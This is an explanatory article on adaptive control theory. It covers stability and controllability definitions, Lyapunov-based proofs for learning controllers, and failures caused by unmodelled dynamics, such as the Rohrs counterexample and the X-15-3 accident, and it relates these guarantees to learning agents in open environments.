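# Stability and controllability guarantees for learning agents when the environment exceeds their model

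## What do "stable" and "controllable" mean for a system that learns?

Adaptive control is the branch of control theory in which a controller learns about a system while steering it. The field grew out of autopilot design in the 1950s. High-performance aircraft met too wide a range of operating conditions for a controller with fixed settings, as Annaswamy and Fradkov recount in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021). Over the following decades, researchers proved theorems of the form "if the system belongs to this class, then this learning controller keeps it stable." Understanding what such a theorem covers requires a few definitions, most of which can be illustrated with a single equation.

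### A plant and its loop

Engineers call the system under control the plant. The term takes in whatever part of the surroundings responds to the controller's actions. The plant's state is the set of variables that, together with future inputs and disturbances, determine what the plant will do. About the simplest plant worth studying has a single number for its state:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t) + w(t+1)

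Here x(t) is the state at step t, u(t) is the controller's input, w(t+1) is an outside disturbance, and a is a constant. Suppose x is how many degrees a chemical reactor is above its target temperature. If a = 1.2, the reaction heats itself, and without input or disturbance any deviation grows by 20% at each step. A deviation of 10 degrees becomes 12, then 14.4, and after twenty steps about 383.

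An input worked out in advance, u(0) = −12, brings a deviation of 10 to zero in one step. If the true deviation was 10.1, however, 0.12 degrees remain, and forty steps later they have grown to about 176. A feedback law avoids this by choosing each input from the observations made so far. Under the law u(t) = −0.9 x(t), plant and law together form the closed loop x(t+1) = 0.3 x(t) + w(t+1), and with no disturbance a deviation of 10 shrinks to 3, 0.9 and 0.27. The error in the first measurement no longer matters, because the controller measures again at every step.

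A feedback law can be much more complex than multiplication by −0.9. *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent* (Liu, 2026) defines one as any sequence of functions that turn the whole history of observed states into the next input. A controller that uses past states to keep revising its estimate of *a* is therefore a feedback law.

### Stability

"Stable" has several meanings, and a theorem about one may not hold for another. The weakest is boundedness, which means the state never passes some finite limit. Asymptotic stability is stronger and means that a state that starts near the target stays near it and converges to it, as the reactor does under feedback when nothing disturbs it. Under a persistent disturbance, the state can't be expected to converge. If w can be anything between −1 and 1, the reactor's deviation settles only to within 1/(1 − 0.3),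 or about 1.43 degrees.

Input-to-state stability covers both situations in one inequality. In the discrete-time form in *Differentially Private Average Consensus* (2015), the size of the state at step t is at most β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(largest disturbance). The function β decreases to zero over time, so the starting point stops mattering, and γ grows from zero with the size of the disturbance. For the reactor, β is 0.3^t |x(0)| and γ multiplies the largest disturbance by 1.43.

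Every asymptotically stable linear system is also input-to-state stable, but a nonlinear one may not be. Sontag (2021), in *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior*, gives the continuous-time example dx/dt = −x + (x² + 1)d, which arises when a feedback law cancels a plant's nonlinearity but the actuator has an error d. With d = 0 every state decays to zero, so the design is provably stable if there is no actuator error. With d held at 1 the right-hand side never falls below 3/4, and the state grows without limit. This can happen even when the error decays to zero: if d = 1/√(2t + 2) and the state starts at √2, the state follows √(2t + 2). Sontag fixes this by adding −x to the feedback law, which produces a cubic pull toward zero strong enough to dominate the error.

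The usual tool for such proofs is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function of the state that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If it never increases along any trajectory, trajectories that start near the target stay near it. If it strictly decreases everywhere except at the target, the state converges to the target. Neither conclusion requires solving the equations of motion. For the undisturbed reactor, V(x) = x² works, since each step multiplies V by 0.09. With disturbances of up to 1, V still falls whenever the deviation exceeds 1.43, which gives the earlier bound again. Nobody has a general method for finding these functions. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) describes constructing them as hard work and reports that much of the adaptive control literature of the past three decades has been devoted to it.

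When a controller learns, "stable" has to describe both the plant's state and the controller's estimate of a, because the estimate changes from step to step and affects the next input. Annaswamy and Fradkov point out that estimating and controlling at once makes the loop strongly nonlinear, even when the plant is linear. A stability proof must show that the state and the estimate both stay bounded, but it need not show that the estimate reaches the true value of a. For example, a controller that wrongly estimates a as 0.9 applies u = −0.9 x and still stabilizes the reactor.

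### Controllability and stabilizability

Stability describes a closed loop. Controllability describes what the plant would allow: a plant is controllable if some sequence of inputs can move its state from any value to any other. The reactor passes trivially, since u acts directly on its only variable. Add a second vessel, heated by the first, that receives no input of its own:

x₁(t+1) = 1.2 x₁(t) + u(t)

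x₂(t+1) = 1.1 x₂(t) + x₁(t)

In matrix form this is x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t), and two steps give x(2) = A²x(0) + AB u(0) + B u(1). The two inputs can therefore shift the state by any combination of the columns B and AB. Here B = (1, 0) and AB = (1.2, 1) point in different directions, so their combinations fill the plane and the plant is controllable. For example, starting from (0, 0), the inputs 1 and then −1.2 reach (0, 1). Controllability requires only that the inputs can reach a state, not that they can hold it there, and in this case x₂ becomes 1.1 at the next step.

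A system with n state variables passes the Kalman rank test if the matrix formed by placing B, AB, and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side has rank n. Further terms cannot raise the rank because, as the course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show, every higher power of A is a combination of the lower ones. Some discrete-time texts call this property reachability and use "controllability" for a weaker property, the ability to steer any state to zero. A handout from Purdue University describes a plant with two state variables that has only the weaker property. Its matrix has rank one, but every state reaches zero within two steps with no input because A² = 0.

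If the pipe between the vessels is cut, x₂(t+1) = 1.1 x₂(t). Then AB = (1.2, 0) lies along B, the rank drops to one, and no input affects x₂, which grows by 10% per step. If the factor were 0.5, the inputs still could not affect x₂, but it would decay to zero on its own. Such a plant is stabilizable, meaning that some feedback law can make the closed loop stable even though the inputs cannot move every variable. For a linear plant to be stabilizable, every part of the motion that the inputs cannot affect must already be stable. No controller can compensate for an actuator that cannot affect an unstable direction. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (2026) makes this point about robots.

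The rank test does not account for the size of the inputs. Suppose the original reactor's cooling can remove at most one degree per step. Once the deviation passes 5 degrees, it grows by more than one degree per step, and no permitted input can bring it back, even though the plant passes the test. The test also does not depend on what the controller knows, but choosing the inputs 1 and −1.2 required knowing the number 1.2.

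### Three kinds of ignorance

The proofs treat three kinds of uncertainty about the plant differently. Parametric uncertainty means that the form of the equations is known but some numbers in them are not. For example, the reactor follows x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t) + w(t+1), with a unknown. A disturbance is an outside push, random or bounded, that does not depend on what the controller does. Unmodelled dynamics are behaviour of the plant that the model's equations cannot express, and they may depend on what the controller does. Annaswamy and Fradkov give each its own symbol in a single equation, and note that engineers sometimes leave dynamics out deliberately to simplify the computation.

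Suppose a small fault makes the reactor's cooling act one step late, so that the true plant is x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t−1). The law u = −1.2 x is ideal for the plant in the model, where it removes any deviation in one step, but on the true plant it produces oscillations that grow by nearly 10 per cent per step. The weaker law u = −0.9 x still stabilizes the true plant, with oscillations that slowly fade. An engineer who trusts the model might attribute the discrepancy at each step to w. But the discrepancy equals u(t−1) − u(t), which grows as the controller's own inputs grow. It will eventually exceed any limit fixed in advance, so a theorem that assumes a bounded disturbance does not apply.

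This kind of ignorance can arise even when the exact equations are known. Li (2026), in *Handling Control System Uncertainty*, gives the exact nonlinear equations for a pendulum on a cart but balances it using a linear model. The controller works when the pendulum starts near upright and tends to fail when it starts far from upright, because the linear model is inaccurate there. Vernade and colleagues model each joint of a simulated running robot as a linear system plus a "disturbance" that stands for all the nonlinear effects, and consider the model useful if that term is small. It is disputed whether control theory routinely treats complexity as noise, but it can keep the two separate. For example, *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) treats the error of a neural-network model as an unmodelled term that may depend on the inputs, and proves stability only while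 that term stays below a threshold.

### Fixed laws and learning laws

Robust control handles uncertainty about the plant with one fixed law that works for every plant within a stated distance of a nominal model. Suppose the engineer knows only that a lies between 0 and 1.8. Under u = −0.9 x, the loop multiplies the deviation by a − 0.9, which lies between −0.9 and 0.9, so the same law stabilizes every plant in the range. But if a is 1.8, disturbances of size 1 can build up to a deviation of 10 under this law, whereas a controller that knew a could hold the deviation to 1. No fixed gain can stabilize every plant if the range of possible values for a is wider than 2.

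*Physical AI* points out that no controller is robust to unspecified uncertainty of arbitrary size. Li describes the spirit of robust control as finding methods that work however the uncertainty turns out, but this overstates what it can do. Li's own treatment limits the uncertainty by using matrices whose entries have known minimum and maximum values.

Adaptive control updates the control law as data arrive. If a is 5, the fixed law fails because the deviation grows by a factor of 4.1 per step. A learning controller might apply no input at first. Suppose the deviation then goes from 10 to 50.5, of which 0.5 is disturbance. The controller estimates a as 5.05 and acts as if the estimate were true, a policy called certainty equivalence. The next deviation is about −2.5, plus the new disturbance. Nobody had to supply a range for a beforehand, but the reactor ran about 50 degrees too hot while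 the controller was learning.

The controller did need to know the form of the equation. Vernade and colleagues call the corresponding condition in one standard design the matching assumption: there is some setting of the controller's parameters, though unknown, that would make the plant behave as the designer wants. For the reactor, that setting is a gain equal to a. With the delayed cooling, no gain on the current deviation removes it in one step, so an estimator has no correct value to find. *Generalist AI Control* (2026) describes the trade-off between the two approaches similarly: robust controllers are conservative and need bounds on the uncertainty, while adaptive ones need a known structure and a redesign when the structure changes.

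### What a guarantee covers

Both approaches give conditional guarantees. Under Liu's definition of robust stabilization, a feedback law stabilizes a set of plants, known to the designer in advance, if the state stays bounded for every plant in the set, every starting state and every sequence of disturbances within a known limit. The bound may differ from plant to plant and need not be small, so a reactor could reach a destructive temperature and still count as stabilized. Liu's own positive results are stronger, with one bound for all the plants in a set and all starting states up to a given size. A proof that a law stabilizes the set implies nothing about plants outside it.

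Stability also does not guarantee safety. A stable robot may pass through an obstacle on the way to its goal, as *Physical AI* notes, and proving that it stays out of forbidden states takes a separate argument. Stability does not depend on whether the goal is good either, so a malicious controller can be as stable as a well-intentioned one. For example, the law u = −20 − 0.9(x − 100) holds the reactor 100 degrees above its proper temperature. The loop factor is still 0.3, and the same Lyapunov proof applies with deviations measured from the new target.

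An agent that learns and acts in an open environment will always encounter things its model doesn't contain, and some of them will react to it. Proposals to apply control theory to general AI agents depend on whether anyone can define a class of plants wide enough to include such an environment but narrow enough for a proof of stability.

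## How does adaptive control prove that a learning controller is stable?

The simplest proofs cover plants whose only uncertainty is in their parameters. The first adaptive controllers had no stability proofs. In 1958 Whitaker and colleagues proposed the MIT rule, which moves each controller parameter in the direction that reduces the squared difference between the plant's output and an ideal output. Engineers soon found that the rule could make the loop unstable, especially when the adjustment lagged well behind the measured error, as Annaswamy and Fradkov recount. They fixed this by choosing a Lyapunov function first and then an adaptation law that makes it decrease. The University of Illinois' *Adaptive Control* notes credit this redesign to Parks in 1966.

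### The proof for one unknown number

The argument is shortest in continuous time. Let the reactor's deviation from its target temperature follow

dx/dt = a x + u

where a is unknown. The designer describes the desired behaviour with a reference model, an imaginary plant that responds to a command r in the way the real one should:

dx_m/dt = −x_m + r

A designer who knew a could apply u = −k\*x + r with k\* = a + 1, and the reactor would then obey the same equation as the model. Since a is unknown, the controller uses an adjustable gain k(t) in place of k\*:

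u = −k x + r

Write e = x − x_m for the tracking error and κ = k − k\* for the error in the gain. Subtracting the model's equation from the plant's gives

de/dt = −e − κ x

The first term shrinks the error. The second could do anything, because nobody knows κ. Now take a Lyapunov function that adds the squared tracking error to the squared gain error, with a positive constant γ to set their relative weight:

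V = ½ e² + κ²/(2γ)

Since k\* is constant, κ changes exactly as fast as k does, and

dV/dt = −e² − κ e x + (κ/γ) dk/dt

Both terms that contain κ vanish if the controller adjusts its gain by the law

dk/dt = γ e x

which leaves dV/dt = −e². The controller can compute this law from e and x, both of which it measures. The unknown κ appears in the proof and nowhere in the controller.

V therefore never rises, so the tracking error and the gain error stay within limits set by their starting values. This does not yet show that the tracking error goes to zero. V stops falling whenever e = 0, even if κ is large, so it does not decrease strictly everywhere away from the target. But V starts at V(0), falls at the rate e² and cannot go below zero, so the integral of e² over all time is at most V(0).

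By Barbalat's lemma, a function with a finite integral and a bounded rate of change converges to zero. A finite integral alone is not enough, because the function could keep spiking, with each spike narrower than the last. A bounded rate of change prevents the spikes from narrowing indefinitely. Here e and κ are bounded, and x = e + x_m is bounded as long as the command is, so de/dt is also bounded and the tracking error converges to zero.

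The algebra is the same with several state variables. In Annaswamy and Fradkov's version, x is a vector, k is a vector of gains, and a matrix weights the tracking errors inside V. The unknown terms still cancel if the matching assumption holds. In *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches*, Annaswamy, Guha and colleagues (2021) use this error equation to support a policy learned by trial and error in simulation. The simulated plant is the reference model, and an adaptive inner loop makes the real plant behave more like it. Their first stability theorem covers plants whose nonlinear effects depend only on the state and enter through the same channel as the input. They tested the design on a simulated quadrotor landing on a moving platform.

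### A run in numbers

Suppose a = 3 per hour, so that an uncontrolled deviation grows by a factor of about 20 every hour. The reactor starts 4 degrees too hot, the command is zero, the reference model stays at zero, and the controller begins with k = 0 and γ = 1. The equations reduce to dx/dt = (3 − k)x and dk/dt = x². The quantity x² + (k − 3)² stays constant at its initial value of 25, so the deviation and the gain move along a circle of radius 5, and we can solve the run exactly.

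| Time (minutes) | Deviation x | Gain k | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 16.0 |
| 8.3 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 13.0 |
| 30 | 1.60 | 7.74 | 8.3 |
| 60 | 0.13 | 8.00 | 8.0 |

The deviation rises at first, because the gain is still too small to stabilize the reactor, and starts to fall once k passes 3. V starts at 16 and falls throughout, so the proof guarantees that the deviation stays below √32, about 5.7 degrees. The actual peak is 5 degrees.

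The gain that matches the reference model is k\* = 4. The controller's gain started 4 below this value and finished 4 above it, so the error was as large at the end of a completely successful run as at the start. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois on the same plant warn that the estimate need not converge. They describe the controller as searching through gains until it finds one that works, and mention a possibly poor transient as the drawback.

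The constant γ affects that transient. With γ = 0.01, the gain rises so slowly that the deviation peaks at about 30 degrees. With γ = 100, the peak is barely above 4 degrees, but the gain ends near 43. A gain that high does no harm to this idealized plant, but it can destabilize a plant with dynamics that the model omits.

### When does the estimate become correct?

In the run above, the deviation died out before the controller had learned the right gain, leaving it nothing more to learn from. If the designer had instead held the command at r = 1, x would have had to settle at 1. A steady state there requires 3 − k + 1 = 0, so k would have converged to the correct value of 4.

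The general condition is persistent excitation of φ, the vector of signals that multiply the unknown parameters. Annaswamy and Fradkov call φ persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a level α > 0 such that the integral of φφᵀ over every window of length T is at least α times the identity matrix. At any moment, φφᵀ carries information about only one direction in parameter space. The condition requires the signals to cover all directions within each window, with at least a minimum strength.

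With one unknown parameter, the controller can find the correct gain as long as x does not fade away, but with two it needs a more varied signal. Suppose the strength b of the input is also unknown, and the controller applies u = −k x + l r with two adjustable gains. If a = 3 and b = 1, the correct pair is k = 4 and l = 1. But under a constant command, the pair k = 5 and l = 2 also holds x exactly at r. The two pairs behave differently only when the command changes, because the second makes the plant respond twice as fast as the reference model. A sinusoidal command would reveal the error, because the plant's response lags behind the command and the two signals do not stay in proportion.

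Stability without learning is useful because a controller that had to identify its plant before it could be trusted would be dangerous in the meantime. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe the field's practical aim as acceptable behaviour from the start, with learning to follow if conditions allow. But good regulation tends to remove the variation, or excitation, that learning depends on, and nothing in the loop restores it. Feldbaum described this conflict around 1960 under the name dual control, in which an ideal input both steers the plant and probes it. If disturbances arrive while excitation is missing, the parameter estimates can also drift to values that make the loop briefly unstable, causing bursts of tracking error.

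### The self-tuning regulator

The other main design, the self-tuning regulator, was developed in discrete time for plants with random disturbances. At each step it fits the unknown parameters to all the data so far by least squares, then chooses its input by certainty equivalence.

Its stability has a different explanation from that of the model reference design. Take the noise-free reactor x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t), with u(t) = −â(t) x(t), where â is the estimate. The controller predicts that the next deviation will be zero, so whatever deviation it finds is its prediction error. A simplified relative of least squares, the projection algorithm, corrects the estimate by

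â(t+1) = â(t) + x(t) x(t+1) / (1 + x(t)²)

Let D = a − â be the parameter error. The next deviation is D(t) x(t), and the next parameter error is D(t)/(1 + x(t)²). The parameter error never grows, and it shrinks most when the deviation is large. It follows that the sum of x(t+1)²/(1 + x(t)²) over all time is at most D(0)².

If a = 5 and the first estimate is 0, that total is limited to 25. Starting from 10 degrees, the deviation grows to 50, which adds 24.75 to the total. The next deviation is 2.5 and the one after that about 0.00005. Because the total is limited, the ratios must approach zero, so eventually each new deviation is less than half of √(1 + x²), where x is the deviation one step earlier. From then on the deviation stays bounded, and it converges to zero. Annaswamy and Fradkov summarize the general theorem, due to Goodwin and colleagues, that for linear plants with several unknown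 parameters and no noise, inputs and outputs stay bounded and the output converges to the commanded one.

Random noise prevents the output from settling exactly on its target. Goodwin, Ramadge and Caines proved that the squared tracking error, averaged over time, is still as small as it can be, a property that Kumar and Praly (1987) call self-optimality. By this measure, a controller that doesn't know the parameters does as well in the long run as one that does. But the average is taken over infinite time, so the error could still be large in the first hundred steps.

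Least squares itself produced a surprise. Åström and Wittenmark (1973), in *On Self-Tuning Regulators*, considered noise that is correlated from one step to the next, which biases the estimate. They proved that if the estimates converge, the resulting control law is nevertheless the one that minimizes the variance of the output. A reactor shows why:

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t) + w(t+1) + 0.5 w(t)

Here the w's are independent with variance 1, and the controller fits only the number multiplying x(t). If the estimate were the true value, 1.2, the deviation would be w(t+1) + 0.5 w(t), with variance 1.25. Successive deviations would be correlated, and this correlation would raise the least-squares estimate. At 1.7 the correlation disappears and the estimate stops changing. The deviation is then just w(t+1), with variance 1. No controller can do better because w(t+1) is unpredictable, so 1.7 is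 the best gain even though it is not the plant's true coefficient.

That theorem assumed convergence. *Self-Tuning Regulators* (Åström, 1975) reports a global stability result by Ljung and Wittenmark for least squares estimation combined with minimum variance control. The result requires the designer to know the plant's time delay and the coefficient with which the input first acts, along with the minimum-phase condition explained below. By then these regulators were running a paper machine and an ore crusher, and one had been steering a supertanker for more than a year. Engineers still had to choose the number of parameters, the sampling rate and the rate at which old data lost weight. According to Åström, their most common mistake was to try a self-tuner with a control design that would have failed even if the parameters had been known.

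A biased estimate can agree with an optimal control law only with this kind of objective. Annaswamy and Fradkov, citing work by Becker and colleagues, report that if the cost also penalizes large inputs, the estimates have a positive probability of settling on false values. Campi and Kumar later added a term to the least-squares criterion that favours plants with a low optimal cost. Under further assumptions, this gave a stable but suboptimal solution.

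Certainty equivalence can also fail when the effect of the input is unknown. *Towards a Unified Theory of Parameter Adaptive Control* (Morse, 1990) gives an example with the plant dy/dt = a y + g u. Suppose the controller's estimate of a is exact, but its estimate of g and its feedback gain have both reached zero. It applies no input, so the data contain no evidence about g. Its model fits every observation exactly, learning stops, and the output grows like e^(at). If the designer knows the sign of g, a modified adjustment law prevents the estimates from getting stuck at this point. Work on the unknown input gain continues, for instance in *Control and Identification in Least-Squares Self-Tuning Regulation with Unknown Input Gain* (2026).

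### The classical assumptions

Morse lists four assumptions that the classical stability proofs depend on for linear plants with one input and one output, and dates the first algorithm proved stable under those assumptions to 1978.

One assumption is that the designer knows the sign of the input gain, that is, whether increasing the input raises or lowers the output. In the Lyapunov proof, this sign determines the direction of the adaptation law, so with the wrong sign each correction makes the controller worse.

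The designer must also know the relative degree, which is the number of integrations between the input and the output or, in discrete time, the delay before an input affects the output. It is one for the single reactor and two for the second of a pair of vessels when the heat has to pass through the first. If it is greater than one, the simple adaptation law no longer makes V decrease, because the error arrives too late to be paired with the signal that caused it, and designers have to add filters or auxiliary error signals.

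A bound on the plant's order limits how many state variables it may have. The controller has a fixed number of adjustable parameters, and if the plant has more state variables than they can account for, no setting of them may be correct. This assumption is the hardest of the four to carry over to an open environment, because nobody has a count for a city or a market comparable to a chemical engineer's count of the vessels in a plant.

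Finally, the plant must be minimum phase, which means that holding the output on target does not make any other signal in the loop grow without limit. For example, if the plant is y(t+1) = a y(t) + u(t) + 2u(t−1), the controller must choose u(t) = −2u(t−1) to keep y at zero, which doubles the size of the input at every step. An input that starts at 0.001 passes 1,000 after twenty steps, while the output stays at zero. The matching gain exists for this plant, but using it destroys the actuator.

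None of the four conditions limits the size of the unknown parameters, so the guarantees are global in that respect. The tracking error converges whether a is 3 or 3,000, though the deviation may be enormous along the way.

### How little does the designer need to know?

In 1983 Morse conjectured that no controller with a single adjustable variable could stabilize every first-order plant dy/dt = a y + q u without knowing the sign of q. Nussbaum disproved the conjecture the same year, in *Some remarks on a conjecture in parameter adaptive control* (1983). The idea is to try both signs in turn, with growing strength. A simple controller of this type is

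u = y z² cos z, with dz/dt = y²

As z increases, the feedback gain z² cos z swings between positive and negative values of increasing size. Multiplying the plant's equation by y and integrating, with z starting at zero, gives

½ y² = ½ y(0)² + a z + q (z² sin z + 2z cos z − 2 sin z)

If z grew without bound, the term q z² sin z would eventually outweigh a z and make the right-hand side negative, whatever the sign of q. This is impossible because the left-hand side is a square. So z stays bounded, the integral of y² is finite, and y goes to zero by Barbalat's lemma.

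The drawback is a period of feedback in the wrong direction. With a = 1 and y(0) = 1, the output peaks at about 2.3 if q = 1 and at about 7.1 if q = −1. Noise is a worse problem, because z accumulates squared measurements and can only rise. Fu and Barmish (1986), in *Adaptive Stabilization of Linear Systems Via Switching Control*, simulated this controller with a measurement error of amplitude 0.25 and found that the error destabilized the loop. Helmke and Prätzel-Wolters (1987) saw similar behavior in related controllers when they added arbitrarily small sinusoidal disturbances to the plant. The gain variable kept rising until the feedback changed sign, which caused a burst in the output. When they replaced y² with y in the law for the gain, the bursts disappeared, even with a disturbance of amplitude 1,000.

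Researchers soon removed other assumptions. Morse designed a controller that stabilizes any minimum-phase plant of relative degree one or two without knowing the sign of the gain or a bound on the order. Then Mårtensson, in *Adaptive Stabilization of General, Multivariable, Continuous- or Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (1985), removed the minimum-phase and relative-degree conditions. The designer needs to know only an integer l such that some fixed linear controller with l internal state variables would stabilize the plant. A later paper, *Adaptive Stabilization Without High-Gain* (1986), describes this knowledge as necessary and sufficient.

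Mårtensson's controller moves along a path that comes arbitrarily close to every possible setting of the gains. Its progress depends on the accumulated squares of the inputs and outputs, so it keeps moving while these signals persist and stops as they die out. Sufficiently small changes to a stabilizing gain leave the plant stable, so there is a whole region of stabilizing settings. The path crosses this region repeatedly, and the search is designed to slow down enough, relative to the size of the signals, for the state to decay during one of the crossings. If l is also unknown, the controller can search over its own number of state variables too.

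The result requires remarkably little prior knowledge, although the plant must still be linear with constant coefficients. Mårtensson called the regulator "absolutely useless for every practical purpose" and valued it only as an existence proof. Fu and Barmish simulated a controller of this type on the plant with a = 1 and q = −1, starting from a deviation of 1, and the output peaked at 300,000 before it converged. The theorem holds in this run, because the state stays bounded and goes to zero. But a smaller starting deviation does not guarantee a smaller peak, so the loop lacks ordinary stability, in which trajectories that start near the target stay near it.

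To recover that property, Fu and Barmish gave up some generality. They assumed a known bound on the plant's order and a closed and bounded set of possible plants, which limits how extreme the parameters can be. Some finite list of fixed controllers then includes, for each plant in the set, at least one that stabilizes it. The regulator tries the controllers in order. It keeps the current one as long as the accumulated squared output over a moving window shrinks by a set factor from one window to the next, and otherwise switches. After finitely many switches it stays with one controller, and the state decays exponentially from a peak proportional to its starting size.

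The restriction to a closed and bounded set excludes families of plants in which an extra component, such as a valve with a slight lag, may be arbitrarily fast. Fu and Barmish acknowledge that their model therefore does not handle parasitics, the small, fast dynamics that engineers usually leave out of their equations.

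## What goes wrong when the model leaves out real dynamics?

Parasitics can also destabilize the standard adaptive controllers. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, simulated these controllers on plants with a small amount of neglected fast dynamics, and the loops became unstable. The controllers' stability proofs, then only a few years old, were correct, but they assumed a known relative degree and a known bound on the plant's order. Rohrs and colleagues called these assumptions unrealistic because every physical plant has high-frequency dynamics that no model captures.

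### The Rohrs counterexample

The controller in the example is designed for a first-order plant, dy/dt = −y + 2u, whose two coefficients are treated as unknown. It adjusts two gains, one on the measured output and one on the command, using a Lyapunov-based law like the one derived for the reactor. The reference model responds three times as fast as the plant, so matching it requires a feedback gain of 1.

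The simulated plant has an additional component between the input and the output. With s standing for the operation d/dt, the plant is

y = [2/(s + 1)] · [229/(s² + 30s + 229)] u

The second factor passes constant inputs unchanged, and its transients die out about fifteen times faster than those of the first. Most engineers would leave it out of the model.

Its effect is to limit the feedback gain. Under the law u = −K y, the first-order plant is stable for every positive K. With the second factor included, the motion of the loop is governed by

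s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458K = 0

and all its solutions decay only if K is below about 17. At that limit the loop oscillates at √259, or 16.1 radians per second. The plant's response at this frequency lags half a cycle behind the input, so feedback meant to oppose a deviation reinforces it.

Rohrs and colleagues started their runs with a feedback gain of 0.65, far below the limit, and varied the command and a disturbance added to the output.

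| Command | Disturbance | Plotted time (seconds) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | 20 | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | 20 | No instability observed |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | 72 | Unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | 560 | Output seems to settle, then unstable |
| 0 | 3.0 | 1,120 | Output seems to settle, then unstable |

### How the gain drifts

The run with a constant disturbance is simple enough to work out by hand. Since the command is zero, the reference model stays at zero and the tracking error is the measured output y itself. The adaptation law multiplies the error by the output, so

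dK/dt = y²

The gain can rise but never fall. Without a disturbance it would stop rising as y went to zero. A constant disturbance d prevents this, because feedback can only reduce the output to d/(1 + 2K). The gain therefore follows

dK/dt = d²/(1 + 2K)²

It keeps rising, but more and more slowly. With d = 3, it passes 17 after about 800 seconds. By then the output has fallen from 1.3 to 0.09, so the controller seems to be working best just before the oscillations begin.

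This failure requires both the disturbance and the neglected dynamics. If the plant really were first-order, the gain would still grow without limit, but the loop would remain stable. A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. In the equation above, the time to reach a given gain is inversely proportional to d², and with d = 0.3 the drift takes about 22 hours. Rohrs and colleagues report the same relation. They also found the drift with a sinusoidal disturbance at every frequency they tried, and filtering the signals did not stop it.

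The run with the fast command became unstable without any disturbance. A sinusoidal command produces sinusoids of the same frequency in the output and the tracking error. The adaptation law integrates their product, which usually has a nonzero average, so the gains move steadily in one direction. The controller multiplies the output by these changing gains and sends a growing sinusoid to the plant. The Lyapunov proof requires the plant's response to lag by no more than a quarter of a cycle, which a first-order plant guarantees. At 16.1 radians per second the true plant lags by half a cycle, so each correction adds to the error. The loop became unstable while the gains were still well inside the range that would be safe if they were constant.

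### Replies to the counterexample

In a commentary printed after the paper, Åström accepted the simulations but explained them differently. A constant command cannot determine both gains, because a whole curve of gain pairs fits it equally well. Disturbances can push the gains along this curve until the neglected dynamics make the loop unstable. Åström argued that a sinusoidal command prevents this drift if its frequency is low enough and its amplitude is large enough to outweigh high-frequency inputs and noise.

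Because the designer can't always choose the command, Åström suggested monitoring the excitation and, when it is poor, either adding a probing signal or switching adaptation off, following the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data." Several practical systems already did this.

Rohrs and colleagues agreed that excitation helps, but did not consider it a complete answer. Excitation makes the ideal loop exponentially stable, so the loop can tolerate some modelling error, though the amount may be extremely small. The fast sinusoid that destabilized their example also counts as sufficient excitation by the usual definition, so the energy has to be at frequencies where the model is accurate, and the designer needs to know roughly which frequencies those are. Until better remedies existed, Rohrs and colleagues recommended using these algorithms only with a known stable backup controller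 or some other safety net.

### The loss of the X-15-3

An adaptive controller had already been involved in a fatal accident. On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3, a rocket-powered research aircraft, broke up during its descent, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace flight accident to kill crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

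That system, the Honeywell MH-96, had no stability proof and did not estimate parameters. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that it raised each feedback gain until the loop began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. The system flew 65 times and reached 354,200 feet. Pilots rated it about the same as the fixed-gain system in the other two X-15s, except in thin air, where it damped the aircraft's motions better.

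The method relied on an oscillation to reveal excessive gain, and hardware effects could delay or mask that oscillation. At high altitude the control surfaces had almost no effect, so the gain rose to its maximum. As the air thickened during descent, the surfaces regained their effect and the gain should have dropped, but slack in the mechanical linkage delayed the oscillation that would have lowered it. Large pilot commands could also saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation signal, and the gain then kept rising past its critical value. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll because the same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, and pitch was using all of their available movement.

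*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a timeline of the last flight based on telemetry and radio transmissions. Starting one minute after launch, arcing in the motor of a wingtip experiment disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. The pilot reported a computer malfunction light and then the loss of the pitch and roll dampers. The aircraft slowly yawed off its heading and entered a spin. It came out of the spin into an inverted dive, and seven seconds later the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

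We can only infer how far the controller was responsible for the earlier loss of control. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, worked from the radio transcript because they had no recorded flight data. They built a nonlinear model of the aircraft and a model of the MH-96, with a simple automatic controller in place of the pilot. They assumed that the electrical disturbance had reduced the right tail surface's effectiveness by 80 per cent.

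With that assumption, the simulated aircraft drifted in heading, paused at about 15 degrees, left its planned path near peak altitude and went into a spin, while the adaptive gains oscillated. The simulation did not reproduce the pilot's excessive wing-rocking manoeuvre, and the simulated aircraft, unlike the real one, never recovered from the spin. The simulation shows that such a failure could have produced a similar flight, but it is not evidence that the failure occurred. The timeline from Barshi and colleagues lists no comparable loss of a control surface.

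Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller. The new controller measured more variables and combined a conventional baseline controller, designed at ten points along the flight path, with an adaptation law that accounts for actuator limits. With the same simulated failure, the aircraft completed its manoeuvre almost as well as an undamaged one. They concluded that all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights would have been safe with such controllers.

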